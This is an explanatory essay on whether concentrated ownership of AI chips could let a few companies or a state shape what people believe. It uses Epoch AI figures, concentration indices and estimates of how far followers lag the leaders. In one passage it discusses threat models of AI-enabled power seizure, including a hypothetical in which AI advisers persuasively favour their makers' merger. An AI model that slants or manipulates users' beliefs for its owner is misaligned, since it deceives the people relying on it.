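# Concentrated AI hardware and control over what people accept as true

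## What the claim says and who makes it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on specialised chips in large data centres, and a small number of companies own much of that hardware. Many people now ask these systems questions that they used to ask a colleague or look up with a search engine. Some researchers and executives warn that, as a result, whoever owns the hardware could gain a great deal of influence over what the public believes. One possible response is to transfer the most capable systems from companies to a government, though that might only change the owner rather than end the problem.

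### From chips to answers

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips. Companies use it for training, which builds a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests.

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, the model processes an enormous amount of text and, at each point, computes a probability for every word that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the word that did come next. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, tells the Google executive James Manyika that this suits language so well because the list of possible words is finite, so a model can assign each one a probability even though no system can know exactly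 which will follow.

A model fresh from that stage can continue a text fluently, but it has no consistent manner until post-training gives it one. Experts write sample answers for the model to imitate, and human raters score its own attempts so that its parameters can be adjusted to favour the kind of answer that scored well. During post-training, developers also set the model's tone, its values and the requests it refuses. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, steers its model with a central set of values and principles instead of a long checklist of forbidden requests. LeCun points out that the supply of possible questions is infinite and expert answers are expensive, so there are always many uncommon questions for which nobody prepared the model. This limits how finely anyone can control a model's answers. An owner who wanted to slant a model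 would have to train in a general leaning and hope that it carried over to questions he had not anticipated.

Inference also uses compute each time a model replies. According to an interview in the Harvard Gazette (2025), OpenAI pays for each ChatGPT reply. Hardware is therefore needed both to build a model and to serve it to millions of people. The argument is mainly about frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. This group changes often, since a model that leads today may be ordinary in a year.

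### What is true and what people accept

Suppose the departure board at a railway station shows platform 7 for the 9.15. Several hundred passengers walk to platform 7, and hardly any of them ask a guard. The board has epistemic authority, which means that people accept its information without checking it. Whoever controls the board can send many passengers to platform 7 even if the train leaves from platform 4, without having any power over the train itself.

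This sort of trust is usually sensible. Nobody has time to verify everything, and people trust the board because it was right on thousands of earlier mornings. Passengers also discover a mistake quickly, when no train comes. But on many questions, such as whether a corporate merger served the country or whether a government could have avoided a war, someone can be wrong for decades and never run into anything that corrects the belief. Control of a trusted source ought to matter most on questions like these.

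The argument about AI hardware concerns what people accept as true. It does not require that anyone can alter the facts, or even that models are especially inaccurate. A source that is right about nearly everything may be better able to mislead people on the few remaining topics, because they have stopped checking what it says.

### The argument in five steps

1. A few owners hold most of the compute.
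2. Compute yields capable models, so the best models belong to those owners or to firms that depend on them.
3. Large numbers of people rely on those models for information and advice.
4. Whoever controls a model can shape its answers.
5. The answers shape what people believe.

The conclusion, that a few owners of hardware can shape what a society accepts as true, needs all five. Imagine a reader who gives each step an 80 per cent chance of holding, assuming that the steps before it hold. The chance that the whole argument goes through is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33 per cent. A different reader might be certain of four steps and give the remaining one only 20 per cent, and for that reader the whole argument gets 20 per cent. The product can never be larger than its smallest factor. This is the exact sense in which the argument is only as strong as its weakest step, and usually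 it is somewhat weaker than that. (The percentages here are purely for illustration.)

Each step in the argument can hold to a greater or lesser degree. An owner may be able to shape answers on some subjects and not on others, and those answers may move opinion by a little or a lot. One step can also fail while another holds. If compute turned out to be widely spread, or if a firm with few chips could match the leaders, the claim about hardware would fail, but a company with a hundred million daily users could still slant what those users read. If people were unmoved by what chatbots told them, concentrated ownership of chips would remain a problem for competition law and the distribution of wealth, but it would give nobody much influence over what people believe.

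### An older version: monopolies of knowledge

Harold Innis, a Canadian economic historian, made a similar argument about parchment. In *Empire and Communications* (1950), he traced the rise and fall of empires through the media they wrote on, from stone and clay to papyrus and paper. He used the term "monopoly of knowledge" for cases where a ruling class keeps political power by controlling the key communications technology. In ancient Egypt, a standard example, the writing system took years of apprenticeship to learn, so knowledge stayed with priests and scribes.

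The medieval case in *The Bias of Communication* (1951) is closer to the present one, because it starts from a physical material. A religious elite controlled the production of parchment, the durable medium on which copyists preserved Latin manuscripts. Most lay people could not read and depended on priests to interpret scripture. Controlling this scarce material helped the elite control the texts, which in turn helped it control what the texts meant to everyone else.

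The parallel with chips, models and answers is loose in one important way, because an illiterate villager had no way to check the priest, while a person who asks a chatbot about a tax rule or an election can open another website, though they may not bother. The medieval arrangement also did not last. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, notes in *Extreme power concentration* (2025) that the printing press helped to shift power from the church towards city merchants. A monopoly that depends on one medium can be weakened by the next one, and this may also be true of AI hardware.

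### Who makes the argument now

LeCun's version of the claim assumes the least about the technology. In January 2026, shortly after leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, he gave evidence to a group of British parliamentarians interested in AI. CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026) reports him saying that the biggest risk he sees in the future of AI is the capture of information by a few companies through proprietary systems. He said people will need a wide variety of AI assistants "for the same reason we need a high diversity of news media". He later argued at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, that assistants will mediate everyone's information diet and that every model carries an implicit bias, as every newspaper does, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. His remedy is a diversity of assistants built on open models.

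This account doesn't require anyone to be plotting. A newspaper has a slant because particular people edit it, and the slant does little harm while readers can pick up a rival paper. LeCun worries about what happens when there are only a few papers. The comparison probably understates the difficulty in one respect, because a newspaper's rivals can read and attack what it prints, while a chatbot answers one person in private.

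LeCun's evidence complicates the hardware part of the argument. Dan Philps, the fund manager who wrote the CFA Institute piece, concludes from it that the main risks now lie less with whoever secures the most advanced chips than with whoever controls the interface through which people use AI. That would make the first two steps less important than the last three. But LeCun also told the parliamentarians that although some assistants will run on people's own devices, most of the work will have to happen in the cloud. If so, data centre owners still matter to the argument because most inference would run on their hardware, even if anyone can get a decent model.

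In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considers what he calls powerful AI. He means systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. He expects that the hardware used to train such a model could then run millions of copies of it. He lists who might misuse this to seize power, from the most serious threat to the least: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies.

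He admits that it is awkward for him to put AI companies on the list. His reasons follow the five steps closely. These companies control large data centres, train frontier models, know best how to use them, and in some cases are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. They could, he writes, use their products to "brainwash their massive consumer user base". They mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what an AI-enabled autocracy requires would be illegal for a company, or at least very suspicious.

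Amodei supports the last step, from answers to beliefs, by extrapolating from people who have fallen into delusions or romantic attachments with present-day chatbots. He reasons that a much more capable system that knew its users for years could likely persuade many of them to adopt almost any ideology. He gives no measurement of how far ordinary users' opinions move, and he says that nothing in the essay is meant to convey certainty or even likelihood. As a chief executive warning the public about his own industry, he is to some extent speaking against his interest, but he also ranks that industry as a lesser threat than three kinds of government.

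His later remarks qualify the claim about ownership. In February he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that had come about "almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). By August he was saying that the compute powerful models require does tend to concentrate economic power, but that this is very different from saying only one or a few companies will exist (Fortune, 2026).

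LeCun and Amodei share this worry but disagree about nearly everything else. LeCun thinks people mistake the fluency of today's language models for intelligence, and he has mocked Amodei's phrase about a "country of geniuses" in a data centre. Their agreement suggests that the worry does not depend on one forecast of how capable AI becomes. LeCun's version requires only that a few assistants become the usual way people get information, which could happen with roughly the systems that exist today. Amodei's version assumes a machine that persuades far better than anything people have yet encountered.

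Hadshar, writing for 80,000 Hours, a group that advises people on careers, places the concern among three routes by which AI could put extreme power in very few hands. In a power grab, a small group uses AI to seize an existing institution, for instance through a coup with automated weapons. Economic forces could also make a company or country so rich that it can bypass institutions. The third route, epistemic interference, erodes most people's ability to understand what is happening and to act together in their own interest. Hadshar includes under it secrecy, the speed of change, campaigns of persuasion, and AI advisers whose advice favours the companies that built them. This bias could be deliberate, or it could arise because nobody thought about how training might produce it.

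Hadshar illustrates this with a fictional scenario in which two AI companies want to merge, and the merged firm would control 60 per cent of the compute used to train and run American AI. Citizens ask their AI advisers whether the merger is a good idea. Most of those advisers are versions of the two companies' models, and they argue persuasively for it. The scenario includes all five steps. Hadshar calls epistemic interference the least studied of the three routes and doubts that it would produce extreme concentration by itself. She thinks it would mostly help the other two by keeping people from noticing them.

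Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025, asked her why people would believe what an AI tells them about the powerful if they know that an AI is the source. Hadshar answered that one could have asked the same about the internet, where people have developed habits about what to trust. She also expects events to move so fast that nobody could keep up without AI to filter them, and she worries more about journalists and courts than about the general public. She conceded that if AI systems became flagrantly unreliable, people might abandon them and escape the worst outcomes. The dangerous case is a source that is good enough for people to keep using. This seems right, and it implies a tradeoff between getting people to rely on a model and using it to shape their beliefs, because the more crudely an owner slants the model, the more users he is likely to lose.

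### One state in place of a few companies

If the trouble is that a few private owners hold the models, a government could take them over. Hadshar notes that a single developer, having no competitors, would face less pressure to cut corners on safety. She also warns that measures against one danger can worsen another. Stronger government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Amodei's ranking strengthens this doubt, because a state already has the legitimacy and infrastructure that he says companies lack. But voters can remove a democratic government, and they can't remove a company's board. The second question is therefore whether putting the most capable models under one state would reduce the concentration of power or increase it.

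"State monopoly" here means that only the government may build or run the most capable models in its territory. Even strict regulation does not create a monopoly in this sense. Amodei has since called for binding rules modeled on those of the US Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory technical testing of frontier models, but private companies would still build the models, as they still build aircraft. A government that buys AI services or runs a public model alongside private ones does not have a monopoly either.

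The words "in its territory" also matter, because several states could each hold a monopoly at home. Amodei compares that prospect to the rival blocs of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Even if no bloc could overpower the others, each could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI of their own to resist with.

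## Who owns AI hardware and what ownership lets them do

The argument's first step is that a few owners hold most of the compute. The degree of concentration varies along the supply chain. Only one company makes a machine that advanced chip factories need, while dozens own data centres full of finished chips.

### The supply chain

The supply chain for AI chips begins with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to etch circuit patterns onto silicon, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, then fabricates chips to other firms' designs, and Epoch AI puts its share of all advanced fabrication at about 90 per cent. Its share of AI chips is probably higher, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that TSMC fabricates almost every leading one. The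 main exception is Huawei, whose chips come from a separate supply chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of this memory. By the end of 2025, memory accounted for about two-thirds of the cost of a leading AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), and all three makers had effectively sold out. TSMC then joins the memory and processor in a single package, a step that held up the whole industry in late 2024.

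Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the world's AI chips. Nvidia's designs supply over 66 per cent of the computing capacity in use. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four American designers took more than 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor wafers. These figures suggest that a new chip designer could outbid phone makers for wafers but would find very little high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging left to buy.

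A chip designer has little say over what runs on its chips once it has sold them. The company that owns the data centre decides that every day, so the rest of the argument depends mostly on the owners.

### Who owns the chips

Most finished AI chips belong to hyperscalers, the few companies that own the largest cloud data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of Google's capacity comes from chips it designed itself, so it depends less on Nvidia than the others do.

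Companies rarely disclose how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI estimates their purchases from sales. Nvidia tells investors that about half of its data centre revenue comes from its largest customers. Epoch divides that half among individual companies using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's reported capital spending. This check led Epoch to raise its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025 to about 13 per cent, because if the share had stayed at 11 per cent, Nvidia chips would have been a shrinking part of Meta's spending during a building boom. Google's and Amazon's own chips are easier to assign, because Epoch credits them to the company that designed them.

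To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts each one into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip released in 2022. The conversion is based on how many 8-bit calculations per second each chip can perform at its peak. A million of Google's seventh-generation chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion ignores memory and software, and Epoch AI says it is most accurate for training, so it is a less certain guide to how well each owner's chips can serve answers to users.

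The shares are accurate to within a few percentage points at best. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the same finding as about two-thirds, up from roughly 60 per cent. Outside investors own part of some data centres, but Epoch AI counts these as belonging to the technology company. The figures are also going out of date quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is two-fifths of the computing power Google owned at the end of 2025, although some of the chips may have gone to Anthropic, which planned to buy a large number.

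All five hyperscalers are American, and most of the chips are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up there and about 10 per cent in China. An earlier Epoch AI count, of large chip clusters in May 2025, put the US share at three-quarters and China's at 15 per cent. Chinese companies own only a little over 5 per cent in the ownership data, but that excludes chips smuggled past American export controls. Epoch's median estimate of the smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3 per cent of the world's stock, which could explain much of the gap between the 5 per cent owned by Chinese companies and the 10 per cent located in China.

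The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, counts 32 countries with data centres fit for advanced AI development and more than 150 with none. American and Chinese companies run over 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to the agency's *Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. Governments in most of Africa and South America already rely on a few foreign owners.

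### Who uses the chips

The companies that own the most hardware are often not the ones that build the best-known models. OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, for research, training and inference together:

| Developer | Compute used (million H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent interval | Main owners of the chips |
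|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceXAI |

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published yearly figures for the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, and Epoch converted those figures into chip counts. For Anthropic, Epoch had to start from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch allowed for a larger error because a rival's estimate could easily be biased.

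The five medians add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch roughly estimates that 16 million chips were running at the time, which would put these developers' share at 38 per cent. That estimate assumes chips take three months to install. If they take six, only about 12 million were running, and the share rises to about half. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) had similarly concluded in May that the top developers together probably used less than half.

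Much of the remaining AI hardware is not used for chatbots. Google and Meta use many of their chips to choose which advertisements and posts people see, smaller developers train and run their own models, and other companies work on images, robotics and biology. The total amount of hardware an owner has is therefore a poor measure of its influence over chatbots, though a system that chooses the posts in someone's feed also affects what that person believes.

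Frontier developers' share of the world's AI compute is likely to grow. OpenAI's compute has been quadrupling each year, while the world's stock has been tripling. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20 per cent between them and kept growing at that relative pace, they would use about 80 per cent within five years. Epoch offers this as a naive illustration, and doubts that chip production could support such growth for long without a dramatic change in the economy. Most of the compute would still belong to the companies renting it out, unless OpenAI and Anthropic bought much more of their own.

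### Measuring the concentration

Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, five equal firms score 2,000 and a hundred equal firms score 100. The 2023 merger guidelines from the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

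Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports Epoch's figures for each hyperscaler. With a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, the calculation looks like this:

| Owner | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share (per cent) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25 | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5 | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5 | 156 |
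| Meta | 2.25 | 11.25 | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5 | 25 |
| **Total** | **14.25** | **71.25** | **1,239** |

The other 29 per cent includes about 4 per cent owned by CoreWeave, the largest specialist AI cloud company, and about 3 per cent owned by SpaceXAI. If all Chinese companies are counted as one owner with 5 per cent, the index comes to about 1,290. That leaves about 17 per cent whose owners Epoch mostly cannot identify. Even if one company owned all of it, the index would reach only about 1,570.

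Ownership of AI compute falls below the US threshold for high concentration. If Microsoft bought every chip Amazon owns, the index would rise from about 1,290 to about 1,730, still under the threshold. Earlier stages of the supply chain are far more concentrated. Nvidia's 66 per cent of capacity alone contributes more than 4,300 points to the index for chip design, TSMC's 90 per cent contributes 8,100 for advanced fabrication, and the market for ASML's machine scores the full 10,000.

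The lower number isn't very reassuring, because the index is most useful for markets in which customers can switch sellers, and a large AI developer often can't. Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than either CoreWeave or Oracle owned. Meta owned enough chips but has no cloud business, so only Google, Microsoft and Amazon could have supplied all of Anthropic's computing power on their own, and they had other customers to serve.

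Anthropic rents chips from several companies, which protects it from any one of them as long as the others have spare capacity. But capacity was short in 2026, and the price of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30 per cent. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst, told Network World that hyperscalers can influence price, terms and availability in "a market that literally has no other choice". That is an overstatement, because the hyperscalers compete with one another and smaller clouds exist. But he is right that having several sellers helps buyers little when most of those sellers are sold out.

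### What an owner can do

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) why hardware is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can easily copy data or an algorithm, and nobody knows how many copies exist. Chips are physical objects, so their owner can keep other people from using them, outsiders can count them, and a large number in one place is hard to hide. They also come from very few suppliers.

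The evidence suggests that AI data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks them through satellite images and building permits, and now covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. Restricting access to chips has proved harder. Epoch estimates that compute equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s has been smuggled into China, compared with about 400,000 that Chinese customers bought from Nvidia officially. Still, chips are harder to smuggle than algorithms are to steal, because chips have to be physically moved across a border and an algorithm can be sent as a file.

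Sastry and colleagues wrote that governments could use compute to see who is developing what, direct resources towards some uses, and enforce rules by cutting off access. A private owner of chips can do versions of all three of these things without a law. The paper's warning that badly designed government controls could threaten privacy and centralise power therefore applies to private owners too.

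The most direct of these powers is refusing service, which one company can do even to part of a powerful state. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some cloud storage and AI services from a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The Guardian also reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon. Refusals are usually limited in this way, because they do much less harm when another provider will take the customer.

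The same case shows some of what an owner can learn about its customers. Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's content during its review. Its business records were enough to show that the ministry was using storage in the Netherlands and AI services. An owner's records would probably also reveal a large training run, since someone has to pay for thousands of chips running for weeks, but not what the model was learning. Owners that also invest in their customers may learn more. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, and found that such deals can give the cloud company sensitive technical and business information that others lack.

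Owners also set the price. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of SpaceXAI's first large data centre, Colossus 1, and part of its second. Anthropic had spent about $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and Epoch thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium. Rising demand alone could push the price up, so the deal doesn't prove that SpaceXAI abused its position. Either way, a developer without its own chips has to pay much of its revenue to companies that have them. Large owners also pay around 5 to 10 per cent less for Nvidia servers than smaller clouds do, according to figures Epoch uses from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

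When chips are short, the order in which customers get them may matter more than the price. In January 2026, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors that the company gave new chips first to its own Copilot products and research teams, and that its cloud business got what remained. She said the cloud business would have grown by more than 40 per cent if it had received all the chips that came online in the previous two quarters. Microsoft was favouring its own AI over its cloud customers, and it presented this to shareholders as a sensible business decision.

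But owners do not always put their own models first. Google rents chips to Anthropic, whose Claude competes with Google's Gemini. SpaceXAI, which had the least compute of the five developers in Epoch's table, let a rival have an entire data centre. Rent on that scale is evidently worth more to some owners than a head start for their own models. (How much of a head start extra chips would buy is a separate question.)

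### The landlord and the answers

None of these powers lets a chip owner decide what a tenant's model says. Claude's values and manner come from Anthropic's post-training, and they are the same whether Claude runs on Amazon's chips or Google's.

An owner could try to change a tenant's model indirectly by threatening to withdraw its chips. In some cases the threat would be serious. Amazon-designed chips probably made up about half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, and no developer can replace half its capacity in a month. But the owner would risk billions of dollars in rent, and the people it threatened could refuse or tell a journalist. It could more easily use this leverage to weaken or shut down a model than to slant one secretly.

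An owner has more opportunity to interfere with answers when it runs the tenant's model itself, because it handles the questions and the replies. The model is still the one the developer trained, however. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to outside developers' models through their own cloud services, and Epoch notes that the developer may lack operational control over the compute involved. These services accounted for roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

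Google, Meta and SpaceXAI each own chips and also train a model. Google does the most of both, and it also puts AI-written answers at the top of its search results. But its control over what Gemini tells people comes from employing the staff who train Gemini. If Google sold all its chips and rented them back, as OpenAI rents from Microsoft, it would have as much control over Gemini's answers as it has today.

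## How much of a lead in models a lead in hardware buys

The second step of the argument is that compute yields capable models, so whoever has the most chips ends up with the best models. The importance of this advantage depends on how long it lasts. If rivals can match a company's best model within weeks, its chips give it little control over what people believe. If they need ten years, the company is in something like the position of the medieval clergy. The useful measure is therefore the lag, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability.

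### Why each gain costs a multiple of the last

With more training compute, a developer can build a model with more parameters and train it on more text. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. After allowing for release date and developer, it finds that ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2.

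Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly, so its odds are 1 to 1. On this estimate, ten times the compute raises the score to 69 per cent, and three more tenfold increases raise it to 83, 91 and then 96 per cent. The first increase adds 19 points and the fourth adds fewer than five, although the final model takes a thousand times as much compute to train as the one that scored 69 per cent.

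*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) calculates from a standard scaling law, a formula that researchers fitted to many training runs, that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much compute. On the curve that Mertens and colleagues found, halving it takes a little under ten times as much once a model gets most questions right. On both estimates, a developer has to keep multiplying its compute to keep improving.

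A lead in chips largely determines who has the best model, but it is a much less reliable guide to who has a good one. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of frontier models' performance to compute, but across all 809 models it explained only about a third of the differences in score. Among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times more efficient than others, and a single company could train two models whose efficiency differed 40-fold.

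### Turning a hardware gap into a delay

Developers also improve their models by finding better training methods. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by gains in the efficiency of those methods. If a developer's physical compute grows fivefold in a year and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows 15-fold.

Suppose that a leader and a follower both grow their effective compute by a factor *g* each year, and that the leader has *R* times as much as the follower. The follower reaches the leader's present level after *t* years, where *g* multiplied by itself *t* times equals *R*. Taking logarithms gives the lag:

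lag in years = ln *R* / ln *g*

With *R* = 10 and *g* = 15, the lag is 2.30 / 2.71 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months. The leader also advances during that time, so the follower stays about 10 months behind as long as both grow at the same pace.

Suppose that the follower's hardware is frozen, perhaps by export controls, and it gains only from better methods. Its *g* is 3, and it needs 2.30 / 1.10 = 2.1 years to reach the leader's present level. In that time the leader's effective compute grows almost 300-fold, and the follower would then need more than five further years to reach the leader's new level. The follower's lag therefore grows every year, whereas it would stay constant if the follower could keep buying chips at the leader's pace.

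These inputs are assumptions, and published estimates vary. The assumed fivefold growth in compute is faster than OpenAI's fourfold growth or the world's threefold growth. For improvements in methods, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, shrank by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5 times a year.

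| Yearly growth assumed for the follower | Leader's advantage (*R*) | *g* | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 5x, methods 3x | 10 | 15 | 10 months |
| Compute 3x, methods 2.5x | 10 | 7.5 | 14 months |
| Compute 5x, methods 3.5x | 10 | 17.5 | 10 months |
| Compute 5x, methods 3x | 3 | 15 | 5 months |
| Compute 5x, methods 3x | 100 | 15 | 20 months |
| Hardware frozen, methods 3.5x | 10 | 3.5 | 1.8 years |
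| Hardware frozen, methods 3x | 10 | 3 | 2.1 years |
| Hardware frozen, methods 2.5x | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 years |
| Hardware frozen, methods 2x | 10 | 2 | 3.3 years |

If rivals' compute is also growing exponentially, a hundredfold advantage in compute puts them only twice as far behind in time as a tenfold advantage would. This makes it hard for an owner to pull away, because doubling the lag requires squaring the advantage.

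The bottom row uses a lower figure than the published estimates because a follower with frozen hardware may not get the full benefit of new methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress in methods between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. These were the move to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. A developer limited to small training runs would have gained less from both.

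### The lag that researchers measure

Open-weight models offer a rough test of the formula. Their developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and alter them, while developers of closed models only sell access. Many open-weight developers are Chinese companies with far fewer chips than the American leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two of these companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. For a tenfold gap, the formula predicts a lag of about 10 months.

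Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best models of any kind between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months in an earlier count that ended in October 2025. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. For each day in the period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that one.

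"Not clearly better" is a lenient test because an open-weight model can pass it even if it's probably still a little worse. When Epoch required an open-weight model to score higher than the model it was catching up with, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch also warns that its estimate may be too low because open-weight developers seem to tune their models harder to public tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

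The tuning seems to matter a good deal. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions. It measures the lag between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model doing the same. The lag is 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones. The lag was shortest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since. According to the analysis, the private figure could be too high because the outside companies that run open models for testing sometimes run them badly.

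If *g* is 15, the formula gives a four-month lag when the leader has 2.5 times the follower's effective compute, and a lag of 8 to 10 months when it has 6 to 10 times as much. So the hardware gap shows up nearly in full on private tests, while open-weight developers seem to make up most of it on public ones. The private tests are probably the better guide to how a model handles a question its developer didn't prepare for.

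Estimates of the lag in hacking skills fall mostly between those two figures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months in October 2026. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the best open-weight model of June trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 in its earlier tests. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models overall, including closed ones, have trailed American models by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.

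All these figures also depend on which developers choose to publish their models. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but the company has since moved towards closed ones. If the best-funded open-weight developers stopped publishing, the lag would grow even if chip ownership stayed the same.

### How followers stay close

In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 on Epoch's index. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150. Epoch estimates that Kimi took about one-eleventh as much compute to train as GPT-5, though it calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. If better methods triple training efficiency each year, they would account for less than a doubling in that time. Unless the estimates are badly wrong, Moonshot must have made up the rest of the gap in some other way.

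Companies with less hardware might catch up by copying the leaders' ideas. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other companies produced similar models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. But Epoch AI doubts that copying can close a tenfold gap. The leaders can copy published ideas too, and a follower who understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

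A follower can also collect a large number of answers from a stronger model and train its own model to produce similar ones, which the industry loosely calls distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. It doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

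How much a distilled model retains depends on what the developer wants to copy. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and scores 97 per cent on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and 72 per cent on GPQA, a test of advanced science. A model with 1.5 billion parameters distilled from it scored 84 per cent on MATH but only 34 per cent on GPQA. OpenAI's smaller models also tend to do worse on questions that require recalling many facts. A small copy used as a source of information may therefore sound much like the original but answer considerably fewer factual questions correctly. Epoch's Anson Ho guesses that distillation makes up for having several times less compute, but not ten times less.

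Reaching a given level of capability also takes less compute over time. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach one modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers in roughly two years. Smaller models usually take less compute to run as well as to train, so a follower can serve more people with the chips it has.

A lasting monopoly on information is difficult to hold with chips alone, because an owner who wants to shape what the public believes has to let the public ask the model questions, and rivals could use the answers to help train their own models. The owner could reserve its best model for a few trusted customers, but then the public would get no answers from that model. To keep competitors out for years, the owner would also have to stop others from publishing their methods and models, which a government could attempt more easily than a company.

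### When AI does the research

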